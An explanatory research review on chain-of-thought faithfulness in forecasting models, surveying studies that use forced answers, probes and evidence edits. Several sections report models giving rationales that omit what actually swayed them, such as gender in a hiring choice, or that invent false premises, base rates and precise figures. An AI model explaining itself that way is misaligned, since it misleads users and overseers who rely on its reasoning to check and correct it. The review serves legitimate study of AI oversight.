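Suppose a model writes a page about the banana fungus and then gives the Cavendish a 12% chance of losing its majority. Writing the page may have led the model to that number, or the answer may have been settled at about 12% as soon as the model had processed the question, in which case the page only supplies reasons for it. Reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the answer, and a reader can't judge that from the text alone.

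Researchers have four main ways to test whether a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning. They can force an answer before any reasoning (a forced baseline) and see whether it matches the answer given after reasoning. They can cut a chain of thought short and ask for the answer at that point. They can change the evidence in the prompt and check whether the reasoning changes when the forecast does. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something such as the final answer from the model's internal activity as it processes the text.

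### Forcing the forecast first

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues applied three of these tests to forecasts, leaving out only the one that cuts reasoning short. They studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained for forecasting, on questions with short answers drawn from news stories. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing. (The answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court.)

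To force an answer, they started the 32-billion-parameter model's reply with an empty reasoning block and the opening of the answer. The model answered each question ten times this way and ten times with its normal reasoning. The table compares the forced answer with the most common reasoned one, and the model's average stated confidence between the two conditions.

| Question set | Same answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
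|---|---|---|
| Test questions (302) | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera news, late 2025 (491) | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera news, early 2026 (330) | 56% | 0.78 |

Stated confidence also stayed at about the same level, so reasoning made the model neither bolder nor more cautious overall.

Reasoned replies to the same question can differ, so a 67% match doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning changed the other third of the answers. When the researchers sampled ten reasoned replies per question from the 8-billion-parameter version, at most 66% of them gave the question's most common answer. The larger model's forced answers therefore matched its usual ones about as often as another reasoned reply might have.

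Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other two sets. Of the questions the model first got wrong, it corrected 4% after reasoning, gave the same wrong answer to 72%, and gave a different wrong answer to 24%. About two thirds of the forced answers were wrong, so the 4% is only about eight questions.

The model usually gave the right answer a low probability before it reasoned, so the reasoning was unlikely to select it. Reasoning mostly raised the token probability of the leading candidate, which it did on 67% of questions.

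Sarfati and colleagues also sorted the test questions by how widely the forced answers were spread over candidates. Where nearly all the probability was on one answer, the model was right 54% of the time without reasoning and 56% with it. In the middle third, accuracy rose from 35% to 39%, and where the spread was widest, from 9% to 13%. These gains average about three points, so this analysis must have scored answers a little differently from the one that found 1.9, but both gains are small. The prompts for the most uncertain questions rarely contained the answer, and the model couldn't supply it by reasoning. A rule that skipped the reasoning when the forced answers were concentrated saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

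A probe gave similar evidence for the 8-billion-parameter version. Using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the probe separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones with an AUROC of about 0.76. The confidence the model stated after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758. A probe that used activity from late in the reasoning ranked forecasts no better but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. Because the ranking was the same, recalibrating the stated confidence might have achieved much of this improvement.

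### What a matching answer can't show

A match between a model's forced and reasoned answers doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. The model may be able to reach "Westminster Magistrates' Court" in two ways, by immediate association or by working out which court handles terror charges in London. When it writes out the steps, they may determine its answer, even though it would have given the same answer without them.

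During training, a model that gets enough practice at reasoning its way to good forecasts may also learn to reach them without writing out the steps. Igoe and colleagues' experiment on biology hypotheses is consistent with this, since training let a model do as well without reasoning as with it. The forced answers therefore show that a trained forecaster can omit most of its reasoning, but not that it would forecast as well if it had never been trained with any, or that an ordinary model could do the same.

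News articles in the prompt may have left little to reason about. When the articles mentioned the right answer, the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly 86% to 94% of the time, compared with about 30% otherwise. However, forced and reasoned answers also mostly agreed on at least one Al Jazeera set whose prompts contained no articles.

Finally, the answers to these questions are names and places. In a yes/no forecast, reasoning can move the probability from 15% to 12% while the answer stays "no". Schoenegger and colleagues' step-by-step prompt moved forecasts an average of 3.8 points further from 50%, and a test that only checks whether answers match would not detect most of that change.

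### When reasoning does change the answer

Whether the answer is settled early depends heavily on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, through their reasoning. They used probes, forced answers, and a separate model that checked whether the text so far pointed to a final answer.

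On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers usually revealed the final answer from the start, well before the other model could find it in the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the accuracy of all three methods started close to chance. With DeepSeek-R1 it then rose together, so the text and the answer developed at about the same pace. The difference between the two question sets was smaller for GPT-OSS.

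Boppana and colleagues give an example of each pattern. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to the option the model finally chose. When asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's prediction switched partway through, around when the model wrote about the difference between the versions.

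Signs of reconsideration in the text were also partly genuine. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in replies where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout as in other replies. But the researchers found that these steps did not consistently come before or after a shift in the probe's output, so the word "Wait" doesn't reliably mark the point where the answer changed.

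Forecasting questions probably include some that are close to recall and some that require combining several judgements. Naming the court for a terror charge is an example of the first kind. Written reasoning contributes more to the answer in the second kind, such as estimating whether three conditions for the collapse of the Cavendish banana will all hold.

Other studies report how often reasoning changes an answer:

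- Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning of Qwen3-4B after each sentence and forced an answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens.
- Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used commonsense, law-school admission and science questions. Reasoning changed the first answer in 25% of cases for ordinary models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the figure was 65%.

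The title of Datta and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. A model could write hundreds of tokens without changing its answer because it is checking for mistakes and finding none, which is different from explaining the answer. Scalena and colleagues found that the steps after a model settles on an answer don't change that answer's probability, and that stopping at that point shortens the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. The later steps are therefore unnecessary on average, but a check that rarely finds a mistake can still be worth doing when a mistake would have serious consequences.

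### Can an internal lean shape the text?

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to change models' answers as well as predict them. They gave yes/no questions to five models with up to 9 billion parameters. On three of four tasks, a probe at the end of the prompt usually predicted the answer with an AUROC above 0.9. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally raised accuracy most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88, as one would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

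The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in random directions. In their reasoning, the models then tended either to invent a false premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", or to state true premises and draw a conclusion that didn't follow.

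Leaning towards an answer can therefore make a model give false reasons for it. It is less certain that this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers kept pushing the model towards an answer throughout its reasoning, whereas a model's normal first inclination may fade or change as it writes.

Probes also need their own controls, because a probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) read a model's activity just before it named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. Their probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but a separately trained probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. With another model and task, they found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The concern about detecting the next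 word applies less to probes that read activity before the reasoning starts, since the next word there is unlikely to be an answer.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can change a model's answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

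In an example from earlier work, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. When the older candidate was a man and the younger a woman, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and in one explanation it cited her problem-solving skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and in one explanation it cited her age and experience. It did not mention gender in any of its explanations.

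Sarfati and colleagues looked for hidden influences of this kind in forecasts. For 354 questions whose prompts contained news articles, they removed one article at a time and compared the 8-billion-parameter model's stated probability and reasoning with those for the full prompt. The probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

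This is a reason for caution when reading a rationale to find out which source mattered, but the 23% is a rough figure because each probability is an average of only three replies. If single replies to the same prompt have a standard deviation of between six and seven points, chance alone would push 35% of comparisons past the five-point threshold, the same share that passed it in the study. Some of the hidden influences may therefore be random movements that no reasoning could have explained.

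The researchers also measured changes in reasoning by word and character overlap, which can miss a change in meaning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this measure can miss. It compared chains of thought from models that gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. These were 96% as similar to each other as chains of thought that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

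When Sarfati and colleagues changed the evidence, a probe tracked the effect on the forecast better than the written reasoning did. The probe's rank correlation with the movement in the forecast was 0.57 across all the changes, while the reasoning's was 0.22, measured only for removed articles. In the 107 hidden cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time. The probe can detect that something moved the forecast but can't identify what it was.

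Models used as graders can also write reasoning to justify an answer they already have. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) attached misleading labels to summaries and found that models grading the summaries often wrote explanations that rationalised the label. A more structured reasoning prompt reduced this rationalising, but the study reports no confidence intervals.

### Open reliance on bad evidence

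When Sarfati and colleagues added a fabricated article to the prompt instead of removing a real one, the model was much more open about what influenced its answer. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%. These figures slightly overstate how often the model mentioned the article, because a mention in one of three replies was enough to count. But even among individual replies that adopted the evidence, only 3.8% did not mention it.

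These forecasts were badly founded, but their rationales were mostly faithful, so a reader could see what each forecast depended on and check it. A reader can't check an influence that the rationale leaves out. The 2.5% and the 23% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators and the researchers measured the reasoning differently.

Newer models behave similarly. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested a simple forecasting system with an article about a fabricated event in its prompt. The system gave that event as the reason for 95% of its forecasts, and only about 6% of its rationales questioned whether the event was real. The fabricated article changed half or more of the decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed about a fifth. Relevance as well as gullibility could explain that gap, because the fabricated articles were written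 to bear directly on the question. An equally relevant genuine article should have changed the forecasts as much, and might have done so.

The models could not reliably tell fabricated passages from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed them single passages and asked whether each was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones.

Doubt can also appear in the rationale without affecting the forecast. When the researchers ran their version of AIA Forecaster with a fabricated article, the final model's rationale included a comment in 29% of runs that only one report described the event or that it was missing from other coverage. But the system uses this model's forecast only when the model's confidence is high, so the doubt rarely changed the result. Someone reading the rationale might reasonably assume that the forecast accounted for the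 weak sourcing.

### Invented figures and plausible stories

A rationale can also contain claims that have no source. For the banana question, a model might write that dominant crop varieties lose their majority in 8% of decades, that exporters will delay replanting because insurers will cover their losses, and that the probability is therefore 12.4%. The model may have invented both the base rate and the causal story, and nobody could estimate this probability to a tenth of a percentage point.

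Even a real base rate would be much less precise. With one such collapse in ten decades of records, the frequency would be 10%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 45%.

Scores can't reveal false precision. If the true probability is 12%, answering 12.4% adds 0.000016 to the expected Brier score. The decimal doesn't harm the forecast, but it may lead a reader to think the number was calculated.

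There is little direct evidence on how often forecasts contain invented base rates or false precision. In the closest audit, Schröder and colleagues classified the content of 1,456 rationales for World Cup forecasts. Generic unsupported claims were rare, but the labels for them were unreliable. A human and the labelling model agreed in 83.2% of cases, only slightly more than chance would produce for such a rare category (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

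Outside forecasting, *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) checked 100 unaltered rationales for answers to factual questions and found unfaithful errors in 11. In Wu and colleagues' clinical study, between 7.7% and 28% of chains of thought contained unsupported claims, depending on the model. These rates depend on the task and on what counts as unsupported, so we can't use them to estimate the rate for forecasts, but they make it unlikely that the problem is negligible.

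An invented figure in a model's reasoning may determine the forecast or have no effect on it. An evaluator could test this by changing the figure, say from 8% to 30%, and having the model continue from there. If the original forecast was 12%, a new forecast near 12% would suggest that the figure had little influence, while a rise to 25% would show that it mattered.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* criticises forecasting agents for relying on narrative, with no interpretable path from the evidence to the probability. Its system starts from an explicit base probability and adjusts it for each factor, so readers can see which number to question. But the base probability still comes from the model, and stating it explicitly doesn't make it better founded.

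### What a rationale does for its reader

Few studies have also tested whether such details make people trust a forecast more than they should. A fair experiment would show people the same 12% forecast alone, with one sentence of reasons, or with a full page of reasons, and ask how much they would bet on it. If people bet more after reading the full page but didn't win more often, the page would have increased their trust without helping them judge the forecast.

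Some indirect evidence comes from the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, where people's ratings of a model's reasoning were almost no guide to whether its prediction was correct.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a reader predict how it would answer a slightly altered question. A second model stood in for the reader and made predictions with and without the explanation. The questions contained hints that had swayed the answers. On a scale where 0 means the explanation didn't help and 1 means it made prediction perfect, explanations from Gemma-4-12B scored −0.19, so they made the predictions worse. Those from Qwen3.5-9B scored −0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. A human reader might be more sceptical, but an explanation that omits the real influence gives any reader the wrong idea of what would change the answer.

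### Answering sub-questions separately

One proposed remedy is to split the question into parts, so that the model has less opportunity to fit each part of its reasoning to a conclusion. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an early Anthropic model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model writes sub-questions about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and compares the dates. It answered the sub-questions either all in one reply or each in a separate request that didn't include the main question.

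| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one reply | Sub-questions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when the reasoning contained an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Splitting the question across separate requests made the answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on the user's suggestion, which the reasoning never mentioned. This method was 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought, though it still beat direct answers with worked examples, at 79.7%. Splitting the question within one reply made the answer change more when mistakes were added to the reasoning, but it also made the model more easily swayed by the user, so separate requests seem to matter for resisting a suggestion.

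A model that ignores an error in its reasoning is less faithful to that reasoning but may well be right, while one that follows every sub-answer will repeat any mistakes in them. The test may also measure how readily a model copies a stated answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that small models given a finished chain of arithmetic tended to copy whatever answer it stated, even though they had worked towards the answer step by step when writing their own chains. Sub-answers state their results plainly, which makes them easy to copy.

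No test settles such questions, since nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to compare with the text. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats existing measures as proxies and recommends using several. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to prompts and studied the answers that changed to match. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, the probability of the hinted answer often rose as the reasoning went on, whether or not the text acknowledged the hint. In models trained by reinforcement learning, it was generally high from the start and hardly moved, even when the text did acknowledge the hint. One measure is therefore not enough, because a test of whether the text acknowledges a hint can disagree with a test of whether the reasoning affects the answer.

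Luo and colleagues repeated Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method on three models from 2026, using questions that can lead a model to rely on social stereotypes. They measured how closely each fact's effect on the answer matched how often the model cited it in its explanation. The method, which uses separate sub-questions, raised this correlation from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78 and from 0.62 to 0.72, but the intervals overlapped heavily. It did not reduce the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-27B, the only model for which they report detailed counts. The model still has the full description when it chooses the sub-questions, so a stereotype can affect which ones it chooses.

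Their own method is to delete every fact that the explanation didn't credit and then run the question again. For the same model, this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. It worked less well for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different facts on different runs.

Neither study used forecasts, but their designs can be applied to forecasting. FutureSearch's system already forecasts its sub-questions without showing the model the main question, but the final call includes all the material, and the forecast can still depend on that material in ways the written rationale leaves out. To check for this, a developer could remove the articles that the rationale didn't use and run the forecast again. Each version would need more than three replies, or ordinary variation between runs could look like a hidden influence.
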